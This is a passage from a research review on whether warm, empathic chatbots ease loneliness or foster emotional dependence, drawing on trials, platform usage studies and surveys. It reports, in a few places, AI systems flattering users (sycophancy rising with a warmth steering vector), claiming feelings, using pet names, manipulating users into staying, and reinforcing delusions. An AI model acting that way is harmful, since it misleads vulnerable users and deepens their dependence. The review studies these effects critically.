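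| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | 5.8 points higher | Allows for intentions at the start |
| Emotional health | No difference | Allows for health at the start |
| Social health, including loneliness | No significant difference | Allows for health at the start |

Warmth made people like the chatbot more and miss it more, but after a month they were no less lonely, anxious or depressed than people who had used a distant version. The estimates for health are precise enough to rule out effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

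Kirk and colleagues also found that people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. The replies may have begun to sound formulaic, or people may have found the limits of what a chatbot could understand. General boredom with the trial can't fully explain the drop, because people found the distant versions slightly more engaging as the weeks went by.

For 23% of participants, sadness about the chats ending rose while liking for the chatbot fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence forming. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a distant one. The estimate rises to one extra person for every 11 who get both a warm version and emotional topics, compared with people who get neither.

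"Dependence" may be too strong a word here. It was measured by how much participants agreed with a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations had finished, and the rise came mostly in the last week, when the trial was about to end. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and about 44% did, with no overall difference between the warm and distant versions.

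The steering vector affected more than the model's comforting language. In tests over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the most distant setting to 89% at the warmest. People may therefore have grown attached to the chatbot because it agreed with them or claimed to have feelings, as much as because it comforted them.

Attachment and appeal peaked when the researchers added half the warmth vector and dropped when they added all of it. They estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was a little below that peak, so ordinary chatbots may already be close to the level of warmth that people grow most attached to.

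People who discussed emotional matters with the model relied on it more than those who debated policy, by 8.6 points out of 100, and ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations). But the emotional chats may not have done harm. People in a separate trial, who had talked to the model only once, were in about the same emotional health a month later as those who had discussed their feelings every weekday. The policy debaters did slightly better than both groups. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats took up time people could have spent on something more useful, though they didn't assign people randomly between the two trials.

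Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. They also thought the warm versions were more personalised, even when those versions remembered nothing about them. Users can apparently mistake warmth for individual attention, which may help explain why a standard comforting reply can feel personal.

### Changing only the empathic wording

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, tried to isolate the effect of a chatbot's empathy. They built three versions of an exercise coach on WhatsApp, all using GPT-4o and the same coaching content. They told one not to be empathetic and let another express empathy in GPT-4o's usual way. The third also looked for cues such as "I could have done better" and responded to them as health professionals do. Thirteen people used all three versions over six weeks.

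Participants struggled to tell the versions of the coach apart, and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. But the more empathetic versions were associated with larger increases in step counts on average and a faster rise in people's intention to follow the advice. The most empathetic version also scored higher on trustworthiness than the one without empathy. If these results hold up, empathetic wording can influence people who don't notice it, and researchers would miss the effect if they only asked people how empathetic a chatbot seems.

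The result may well not hold up, though, because the study had only 13 people. Three versions can be tried in six orders, so only about two people could have followed each order. One person's holiday or injury could noticeably change the average step count. The study also measured exercise, not loneliness or emotional dependence.

All three coaches asked the same three questions at every check-in, including how the person had been for the last two days, so this kind of repetition didn't differ between them. None of the other trials varied repetitiveness either. The trials can support claims about warmth and, more weakly, about time spent chatting, but they can't show that stock phrases make anyone lonelier or more dependent.

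### How relief and dependence can both be true

Side by side, the trials disagree less than their headline findings suggest.

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Reporting loneliness only | Less lonely right after a chat |
| Li | 2 weeks | A human peer or a journal | Only texting a peer reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
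| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | Tiny differences between conditions; longer use went with more loneliness and dependence |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warmer or more distant versions | Warmth increased attachment but not wellbeing |
| *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* | 6 weeks | More or less empathic wording | Possible gains in exercise and trust |

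Much of the apparent conflict comes from when researchers asked their questions. Suppose someone scores 37 on a loneliness scale before a chat every evening, 31 after it, and 37 again by the next evening. A questionnaire on the afternoon of day 28 will show no improvement, even though every chat brought temporary relief. That relief also gives the person a good reason to come back each evening, and they will miss the chats if they stop.

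In a single trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of a chatbot improved people's mood more than distant ones did, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. Emotional health at the end was the same, and people who had used a warm version were sadder to finish.

Missing a chatbot after the chats end isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes a problem if the chats replace something that would have helped more. Li's students got more from texting each other than from texting Sam, so the main drawback of an evening with a chatbot might be that a lonely student doesn't text another person.

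The people in these trials mostly chatted for 5 to 15 minutes a day, far less than the man who spent hours with a romantic persona. The longest follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. It isn't a trial, because the users chose how much to chat. It found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for this rests on assumptions about the people who left. Some users may also have turned to Character.AI because they were already drifting away from their friends.

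## What platform records and surveys of users show

Company records cover far more people than trials do, and they show what people do when left to themselves. In a trial, researchers decide roughly how long people chat and often what they chat about. OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched their records for emotional conversations and found that these make up a small part of chatbot use. Surveys of companion chatbot users also measure how the users are doing, but most can't show whether the chatbot affected it.

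### How OpenAI looked for emotional conversations

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues had a language model read conversations and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to set questions about them. No person read the conversations. The first five questions were broad, covering loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. A "yes" to any of these led to related questions from a list of 20 more specific ones, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey".

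Six of the specific questions were about ChatGPT's own messages, covering affection, desire, demands, personal questions, pet names and claims to be sentient. None covered validation, sympathy or advice, so the main analysis can show that someone came to ChatGPT for support, but not whether the reply began with a phrase like "I'm so sorry to hear that".

The team applied the questions to more than three million conversations (four million, according to the paper's abstract), all in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

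Every emotional cue appeared more often in power users' conversations than in the random group's. Yet for most of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most cues appeared in under 1% of their conversations, or never. For each cue, the top tenth of users had it regularly in their conversations, and a few had it in more than half. The researchers ranked users separately for each cue, so the people who most often sought support weren't necessarily the ones who most often heard pet names.

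Emotional use is concentrated in a minority even among very heavy users. But the study chose those users by how much they spoke to ChatGPT, so it excluded people who only typed, however much they did so. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. In the four-week trial, where people didn't choose between the two, Phang and colleagues found no clear sign that voice made conversations more emotional. People who want emotional conversations probably tend to choose voice.

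The team also followed power users over time. Among those with at least 14 days of use, emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group. This is mildly reassuring, though it may partly reflect how people were selected for the study. Someone who qualified by talking to ChatGPT through one terrible night would probably seem calmer over the following weeks, whatever ChatGPT did.

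### Users who call ChatGPT a friend

In November 2024, 4,076 users from the two groups also answered a short survey. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare their survey answers with their conversations.

| Cue | Share of conversations, users who strongly disagreed that ChatGPT is a friend | Share, users who strongly agreed |
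| --- | --- | --- |
| User seeks support | 10.8% | 21.4% |
| User is affectionate | 15.0% | 26.6% |
| ChatGPT asks a personal question | 26.6% | 45.3% |
| ChatGPT uses a pet name | 0.8% | 11.2% |

ChatGPT evidently talks differently to people who see it as a friend. It may be copying them, since someone who calls a chatbot "darling" is likely to be called "darling" in return. Or the pet names may have come first and encouraged the friendship. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither has much to do with stock phrases of comfort.

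The sample is also unusual because it left out people who used only the phone app. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

### Claude, and the size of a small share

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (June 2025) started from more than 4.5 million conversations and sorted them by purpose. It classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as "affective", a category that includes interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

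Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the coaching and counselling conversations, mainly to protect the user's wellbeing. That is consistent with chatbots' general readiness to agree, but the right rate depends on how often users were wrong, which isn't known. Users also tended to sound more positive by the end of a conversation. However, people often finish by saying thank you, which would make them sound more positive even if their mood hadn't changed, and the study didn't follow anyone afterwards.

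Anthropic's 2.9% is a share of conversations, not of people. Suppose 100 people have 100 conversations each, and 290 of the 10,000 are emotional. Those 290 could belong to three people who hardly use the chatbot for anything else, or to all 100 people at about three each. The first pattern would be much more worrying. Anthropic's percentage fits both, but OpenAI's data suggests that actual use is closer to the first, at least for voice.

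This is why a figure as low as 2.9% is compatible with surveys in which a tenth of American adults have used a chatbot for emotional support. It is also compatible with the 27% in a newer poll cited in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). That poll counted anyone who uses chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice.

Sorting conversations by purpose may also miss some of the comfort that chatbots give. In a separate paper, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people often get emotional support from AI without seeking it. A user who asks for help with a resignation letter and mentions crying at work may get a sympathetic paragraph in a conversation that is classified as a writing task.

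A small share of users can still be many people. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users when OpenAI did its analysis, and about 900 million by May 2026, according to the addiction treatment provider UKAT. If one in a thousand users had been emotionally dependent at the earlier date, that would have been 400,000 people. If the rate had then halved, the number would still have risen to 450,000. A count can also sound more alarming than the equivalent percentage. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) uses a count in its headline, and a million people would be about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

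Rare harm is also hard to find in a trial. If one user in a thousand reacts very badly, a trial with 981 participants will include about one such person, who will barely change the averages. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend studying the heaviest users directly.

Both companies' studies are old by the standards of the field, since they describe models from before GPT-5. Outsiders can't check them against the original conversations, although OpenAI has published its questions.

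### Companion users and their wellbeing

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) reports the most detailed survey of companion users. It covers 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 also shared their chats, a total of 464,687 messages.

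Participants rated six statements about their satisfaction with life, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and sense of belonging. The average of these ratings was their wellbeing score. They also reported how intensively they used chatbots, how comfortable they were sharing personal matters with them, and how many friends and relatives they could confide in.

Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Apparently, many people who come for entertainment form a more personal relationship, or enjoy writing a story in which they have one. Romantic roleplay appeared in 68.0% of the shared sessions, and affectionate lines in a roleplay may express a character's feelings rather than the user's.

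Zhang and colleagues found lower wellbeing among companionship users by all three of their measures.

| Measure of companionship use | Association with wellbeing |
| --- | --- |
| Named as the main reason for using chatbots | −0.48 |
| Mentioned in the person's own description | −0.32 |
| Share of shared sessions that involved companionship | −0.27 |

(The first two rows compare people who did and didn't fit the description, while the third is for a sliding scale, so the sizes aren't directly comparable.)

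These figures are adjusted for how intensively people used chatbots. In the full survey, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing (0.27), which seems to contradict the four-week trial, where people who chatted for longer ended up lonelier. This may be partly because the survey's measure of intensity included not only time spent but also how emotionally connected people felt to their chatbots and how far chatbots had become part of their routine, so a high score partly reflects enthusiasm. Among the people who shared chats, the link between intensity and wellbeing disappeared.

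Self-disclosure made a large difference to the result. Combining the paper's coefficients gives the gap in wellbeing between people whose main reason was companionship and everyone else:

| Comfort with disclosing to chatbots | Wellbeing of companionship users compared with others |
| --- | --- |
| One standard deviation below average | 0.10 higher |
| Average | 0.28 lower |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.66 lower |

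The companionship users who confided most were doing worst, while the more reserved ones were doing about as well as other people. But this pattern comes from roughly 133 users, and when the researchers used people's own descriptions to identify companionship, the effect of disclosure was much weaker and not significant.

### Do unhappy people seek companions?

People who are already miserable have more reason to want a companion and more to confide. That alone could produce all of these associations, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can't rule out this explanation.

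Some of the study's results suggest that people were already unhappy when they began confiding in chatbots. People with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, though only by about three percentage points per standard deviation. Emotional distress appeared in 60.8% of the chats in which users revealed the most about themselves, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent. Confiding in a chatbot is unlikely to have caused that user's unhappiness.

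A shortage of confidants doesn't fully explain the association between companionship and wellbeing. The association was −0.28 in the model that adjusted for self-disclosure and −0.22 in the one that adjusted for the number of confidants instead. Neither model included intensity of use, so it is fairer to compare them with each other than with the −0.48 in the first table. People with the same number of confidants can still differ in other ways, including depression, illness and recent bereavement.

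A better test is to measure unhappiness before people use the chatbot, as the four-week ChatGPT trial did. Phang and colleagues report a slight tendency for participants who started with less social contact to use the chatbot for longer. The correlation was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in use.

*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long follow-up of Character.AI users, does not settle the question. It found no significant direct link between how much people used chatbots at the start and their wellbeing a year later. It reports a tiny indirect effect, of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, in which people who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing.

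The last step of that route also has the original problem, because the team measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing all in the second survey. A depression that began in the eleventh month could explain all three. The main models don't test whether low wellbeing at the start predicted more companionship later, although both surveys included the questions needed for that test.

Other research suggests that the influence runs both ways. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues that found chatbot use and loneliness linked in both directions. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article for the maker of a wellness app, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use predicted more loneliness and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Such a loop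 is plausible, though events between the surveys could again be behind both changes.

None of this research identifies what in the conversations might do harm. Zhang and Zhao are now trying to find out which features of the interaction explain the link (Stanford University, 2026). So far, the survey gives no reason to blame repeated phrases in particular, or even warmth.

### When a chatbot starts talking differently

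Chatbot updates offer a different kind of evidence, because a company changes the product for everyone at once and users don't choose the date. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two such updates. Boles reports that they classified 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each update, taken from Reddit communities devoted to Replika and ChatGPT.

| Update | What changed | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
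| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic roleplay removed without warning | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | GPT-5 introduced, reportedly colder and less sycophantic | 20% | 33% |

Sadness and anger about a loss also increased. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

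The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the rise in complaints. It is less clear how many users were grieving, because these posts, like the complaints about stock phrases, come from people who chose to write, and the team classified language without assessing anyone's health. De Freitas expects ordinary users to react less strongly.

The ChatGPT case comes closer than the Replika case to showing that users were attached to a particular way of speaking. Replika's users lost an activity they shared with their companion, and many would have minded however the chatbot phrased its other messages. GPT-5 could still answer a message about a bad day, but by most accounts with less warmth. That cooler tone shouldn't have felt like losing someone if users had valued only the advice or the chance to type out their feelings.

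Like the man who tried to recreate his GPT-4o persona on another platform, these users didn't find chatbots interchangeable. The familiar phrases may be part of what they missed, as people miss the predictable things a relative used to say. This is a guess, because the updates changed more than phrasing and De Freitas's team didn't compare the wording before and after.

Other people grieved when a chatbot disappeared. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, dozens of its users contacted a researcher named Banks, who told Scientific American about their "deep grief". Their view was roughly that the companion wasn't a person but their feelings were real. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that after Character.AI restricted users under 18, young people wrote about "losing the only 'person' who listens". These cases show attachment to a companion or the need for a listener, but we can learn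 little from them about the effects of the way a chatbot talks.

OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users suggests that most people care more about having access to ChatGPT than about how it talks to them. On average, respondents mildly agreed that they would be upset to lose ChatGPT for a while, and agreed less that they would be upset if its "personality" changed significantly. However, they answered nine months before GPT-5 came out, and people may not be good at predicting what they will miss.

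### Attachment, addiction or dependence?

Researchers disagree about what to call people's involvement with chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to the review, people do form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review proposes that people's involvement with chatbots falls along a wide spectrum.

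"Attachment" has a stricter meaning in psychology than in ordinary speech. In the classic definition described in *Human-AI attachment*, an attachment figure is both a safe haven, someone to go to for comfort when upset, and a secure base, whose support makes a person more confident about exploring the world. People also try to stay close to such a figure and are distressed by separation. The Reddit posts are decent evidence of distress at separation, and the diaries and chat logs show people seeking comfort, but none of these sources shows that having a chatbot makes anyone more confident in the rest of life. De Freitas does use the word, and he doesn't regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security.

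In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question the idea of ChatGPT addiction. According to Bursa's *Study*, they argue that there is no solid scientific evidence of a clinical addiction to such tools.

On the other side, UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that Karen Shen and colleagues found addictive patterns of use that affected people's daily lives. They looked for six components that researchers commonly use to identify behavioural addictions, and distinguished three patterns of use. They don't present this as a clinical diagnosis, so the two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. People can describe cravings and failed attempts to stop without having an established disorder.

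Much of the dispute is about questionnaires, which researchers often adapt from scales for phone or social media use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that scales built around addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. Functional dependence means needing a tool to get things done, as some children need AI for their homework.

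Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), found eight studies of psychological or emotional dependence on AI. Three measured it as an emotional relationship, while the other five used ideas from addiction research even though they were studying something closer to attachment. Comparing their results is risky because a high score may mean a strong bond in one study and a lack of self-control in another.

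The same objections apply to "dependence", though less strongly. The word suggests a disorder, but people also rely on friends, partners and religious practice for comfort, and are upset to lose them. This usually isn't considered unhealthy. Grief after a chatbot update might likewise be a normal reaction to losing something valuable. Frequent use isn't enough to show dependence either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions.

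Researchers still need a term for people who want to cut down and can't, or who feel panicky when the chatbot is offline. "Attachment" is too positive, because it includes bonds that do people good, and "addiction" implies more than researchers have shown. "Emotional dependence" at least specifies reliance on comfort, which distinguishes these people from those who only need help with work. The term is useful as long as it refers to those specific experiences and not to a high score on a scale borrowed from research on something else.

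In Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), De Freitas defines dysfunctional emotional dependence more narrowly, as continuing to use an app even after it has harmed one's mental health, for instance by manipulating the user into staying. According to an article from Harvard, an inconsistent companion, such as one that changes abruptly with an update, may turn a secure attachment into an anxious one. On that view, the company causes some of the distress after an update, and this distress doesn't necessarily mean that the user was dependent beforehand.

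Company records don't contain enough information to apply either definition well. With its question about possible dependence, OpenAI looks for hints that someone relies on ChatGPT for emotional validation or support. A single conversation may well contain such hints, but it usually won't show whether the person has tried to stop or who else they could have turned to.

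## Which users are most affected

A group can be "most affected" by chatbots in three ways. Its members may use chatbots more than other people do, they may be worse off than other users, or the same amount of use may change them more. Only the third shows who stands to gain or lose most from an evening with a chatbot, and it is the hardest to establish.

Users who are worse off aren't necessarily more affected by chatbots. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), social network size and problematic use did. People who worry a lot tend to be lonelier with or without a chatbot, so the neuroticism result doesn't show that chatbots affect them more.

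A larger effect can also be a good one. Suppose a survey asked people to rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10 and got these invented averages:

| | Don't use a chatbot | Use a chatbot | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely people | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Other people | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 |

Most of the evidence about particular groups comes from surveys, which can show that a link is stronger in one group but not that the chatbot is responsible. The lonely users are still worse off than everyone in the bottom row. Yet if chatbots caused these differences, they would be helping lonely people eight times as much as the rest. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning people from both groups to use a chatbot or not.

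### Lonely people

Lonely people seem to turn to chatbots more. The year-long study that Moen described, apparently *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), found this in four Western countries. In the four-week trial, however, people with less social contact used ChatGPT only slightly more.

A Japanese survey suggests that lonely people may also benefit more. Chiba University's news release *対話型「AIコンパニオン」の利用が主観的ウェルビーイングを高める可能性* (2026) describes answers from 14,721 adults, of whom 291 used companion apps such as Replika or the Japanese app Cotomo. On scales from 0 to 10, these users rated their happiness, life satisfaction and sense of purpose roughly a quarter to half a point higher than people who used no AI. People who used AI mainly for tasks such as searching and summarising showed no clear difference.

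The link between companion app use and wellbeing was stronger among lonelier people. It was also stronger among people with a moderate number of friends than among those with very few or very many. Researchers at Chiba University suggest that a companion may work better as a supplement for people who have some friends but not enough. If chatbots simply replaced missing friends, the people with the fewest friends should have gained the most.

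Splitting 291 users by loneliness or friendship leaves small groups, and the release describes its estimates of who benefits most as uncertain. The survey identified companion users by the apps they used, so it could have missed people who confided in ChatGPT. Lonely people who tried a companion app, got nothing from it and deleted it may no longer count as users. The lonely users who remained would then make the app look especially helpful.

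Loneliness looks more worrying when the outcome is dependence. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited from online communities of AI companion users. Participants rated how humanlike their AI seemed and how far the chats met their psychological needs, such as feeling accepted and free to express themselves. The dependence questions covered trying and failing to cut down, feeling irritable or anxious without the AI, and sometimes putting it ahead of real people.

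People were more dependent on their AI if their chats met their needs better or if they found it more humanlike. Lonely people were no more dependent than others who were similar in both respects. But the link between need satisfaction and dependence was stronger among lonelier people. For them, an increase of one standard deviation in need satisfaction came with 0.41 standard deviations more dependence, compared with 0.23 for less lonely people.

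This difference is fragile and explains less than one percentage point of the variation in dependence. When Liu, Shih and colleagues looked only at the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion platforms, the difference shrank by a third and was no longer significant. It was much larger among the 83 people who used something else, so an eighth of the sample accounted for much of the result.

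The dependence scale also includes the statement "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person". This is very similar to the questions about humanlikeness, one of which is about whether the AI understands subtle meanings. Some of the link between humanlikeness and dependence may come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

The Japanese and Chinese results can both be right. Someone with nobody else to talk to benefits more from being listened to, and for the same reason has more to lose when the app is down. The Japanese survey also compares users with non-users, while the Chinese one compares users with each other. A lonely user could be happier than a lonely non-user and still be more dependent than a user with plenty of friends.

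The Japanese result is harder to reconcile with the survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, especially if they had come for companionship. Perhaps only light use helps isolated people, or perhaps the most isolated people are also the unhappiest and use chatbots the most. A survey would need to include non-users and accurately measure how much people use chatbots even to begin separating these explanations.

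### Older adults

Use and dependence also show opposite patterns within a single sample. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, recruited through community health centres. In the previous three months, 168 had used AI for company, to share feelings or everyday experiences, or for reassurance. Most of these users chose Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot.

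Older people with few human contacts were more likely to use AI this way. Of the 100 people with limited networks, 56 did, compared with about a third of the rest. But users were less lonely than non-users, and the gap was widest among people with the fewest contacts. The table shows predicted loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9, adjusted for age, health, income, living alone and several other circumstances.

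| Human network score (0–30) | Non-users | Users | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 (median) | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

Among the 168 users, those more dependent on AI were lonelier. Each additional point on a five-point dependence scale was associated with a loneliness score 0.75 points higher, after adjustment for how often people used AI and how many human contacts they had. Frequency of use had no clear link with loneliness, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

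Together, the two results suggest that most users scored well below the level of dependence at which they would be as lonely as a comparable non-user. A typical user scored 2.7 on dependence and was about 1.2 points less lonely than a comparable non-user. That difference would disappear at a dependence score of about 4.3, but this cut-off is approximate because it combines estimates from two different models.

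The survey can't show that AI made anyone less lonely. People with many friends have less loneliness to reduce, which alone could narrow the gap in the bottom row. A quarter of the users had help operating the app, and a relative who visits to open Doubao also provides company. But the gap was still wider among people with smaller networks when the researchers excluded those users.

In Japan, the link wasn't strongest among people with the fewest friends. This seems to contradict the Guangzhou result, but the Guangzhou analysis modeled the gap between users and non-users as changing in a straight line as social networks grow, so it couldn't have shown a peak in the middle. The samples and outcomes also differ.

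Older people who had lost someone in the past year were about 0.9 points lonelier than others after adjustment. The researchers didn't test whether AI companionship made more difference to them, which would be worth knowing because a newly widowed person seems likely to talk to a chatbot every night.

### Children and teenagers

The evidence on how children use AI chatbots is much better than the evidence on how chatbots affect them. Common Sense Media found that children who use AI daily are more often lonely, but that finding covers all uses of AI and comes from a single survey. The month-long trials of ChatGPT and of warmer chatbots enrolled adults, as did Liu, Shih and colleagues, and a 13-year-old might respond differently.

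In *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, Kitson (2026) reports on a new book by Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Turkle argues that chatbots interfere with a basic part of childhood, learning to tell people from objects. Kitson cites interviews with parents whose children were convinced a person was inside the phone or computer, and criticises chatbots for offering "pretend empathy".

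Interviews like these show that some parents think their children hold this belief. They don't show how common the belief is, how long it lasts or whether those children end up lonelier or more dependent. Turkle's view deserves attention as informed opinion, but it isn't a measurement of harm.

Adults who see their AI as more humanlike report more dependence on it, and the AI label effect suggests that adults discount comfort from a machine. A young child who thinks someone is inside the phone might not discount it, so "I'm here for you" could mean more to the child than to a parent reading the same words. Researchers could test this by asking children of different ages what they think a chatbot is and then following them over time.

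In *Living with AI Companions*, older Character.AI users reported slightly more intensive use and slightly more companionship after a year than younger users who had started at the same level. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of age, but it suggests that strong involvement isn't confined to the young.

### Social anxiety and anxious attachment

People with severe social anxiety seem more willing to try chatbots for support than people without it. For *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 people, most of them aged 18 to 24, and interviewed 17 of them. Only 3 of the 41 people with severe or very severe symptoms said they wouldn't be interested in using a chatbot for anxiety, compared with 16 of the 65 without social anxiety. People with mild or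 moderate symptoms didn't differ significantly from those with none.

These answers, from early 2024, are about willingness to use a chatbot. Only nine people with signs of social anxiety had used one to help with it, and the study didn't measure whether chatbots helped or harmed anyone. Either is possible, since a person might practise difficult conversations with a chatbot and then have them, or might use the chatbot to avoid them.

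In the interviews, participants with severe symptoms mainly valued support without judgment and a chatbot's ability to simulate empathy, while those with milder symptoms cared more about accuracy and reliability. The evidence is slight, but if the pattern holds more widely, a change in a chatbot's tone would matter most to its more anxious users.

People with anxious attachment, a related trait, worry that those close to them will leave or don't really love them, and they often need a lot of reassurance. A chatbot can reassure them at any hour and as often as they ask, which might comfort them or keep them asking.

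Liu, Shih and colleagues also tested attachment anxiety in the same 666 people and found almost the same pattern as for loneliness: need satisfaction was more strongly associated with dependence among more anxiously attached users. This may not be a separate finding, because loneliness and attachment anxiety overlapped considerably in the sample. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers report results by platform only for loneliness, so this result could be as fragile as that one.

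### Depression and proneness to delusion

Depression is difficult to separate from loneliness. Liu, Shih and colleagues cite a 2025 study of college students by Lai and colleagues, which examined whether loneliness links depression to using chatbots for companionship. Such research could help explain who turns to chatbots, but it wouldn't show whether the conversations help depressed students more or less than anyone else.

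Recruitment rules can also exclude the people most at risk. Volpato and colleagues' diary study, for example, accepted only adults who weren't taking medication for their mental health. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the study's fairly contented regular users are weak evidence about someone with severe depression.

Concern about people prone to delusions rests on reported incidents and a plausible mechanism. Kitson mentions a warning from researchers at Oxford and University College London about a "feedback loop" in which chatbots reinforce a form of psychosis. The mathematical model described earlier suggests that even a rational user could fall into such a loop, so people with no tendency to delusion may also be at risk.

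A stronger initial belief could make a user confident sooner, though. In the earlier example, three agreements took a user from 20% to 87% confidence in her hunch. Someone who began at 50% would reach 90% after two. This is a reason to expect a larger effect in people who are already half convinced, but neither the incidents nor the model compares people who are prone to delusions with people who aren't.

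### Gender, language and culture

Almost all the evidence on gender is about use, and the pattern differs by product. *Half Of Teenage Girls In Japan Use AI For Advice* (Bernama, 2026) reports a Japanese government survey of AI users in which 52.4% of teenage girls said they consulted AI about their worries, the highest share of any group. The share among men was below 30% at every age. Yet only a third of the companion app users in the Chiba University survey were women. In Japan, girls and women may be more likely than men to take a problem to AI but less likely to have an AI companion.

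Older men and women in Japan also differ in whether they would rather consult a human or AI. Bernama reports that in another survey, of 1,449 people, 57% of men in their 60s and 70s preferred a human and 25% preferred AI, while women of that age leaned more towards AI. In *Living with AI Companions*, men reported 0.2 standard deviations more companionship use after a year than women who had started at the same level. Non-binary users reported less intensive use and were less likely to continue. None of these results shows that the same conversation affects one gender more than another.

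Stock phrases of comfort may well suit some cultures less than others. Someone who grew up keeping troubles within the family might find it intrusive when a chatbot names their feelings and calls them valid. A friendly phrase can also sound wrong in another language, as it did to the forum user who heard "Let's..." as an order from a boss. But Americans and Koreans have both complained about generic validation, so a complaint from one country isn't evidence of a cultural difference.

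Comparing questionnaire scores between countries wouldn't show whether a chatbot's wording suits one culture better than another. Liu, Shih and colleagues point out that expectations about self-disclosure and obligations to others may change how people interpret the questions. It may be better to measure a relevant trait directly. Xiao (2026) did this in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, asking 843 companion users aged 18 to 29 how far they define themselves through close relationships. But the survey covered only one country and didn't record the chatbots' replies, so it can't show how well the wording suits different cultures.

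To test this directly, researchers could show people in several countries replies to the same problems in their own languages. Some replies would follow the usual template, and others would follow local habits of comforting. Replies written by people from each country would be the baseline. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether readers disliked the template or just a clumsy translation.

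### The evidence by group

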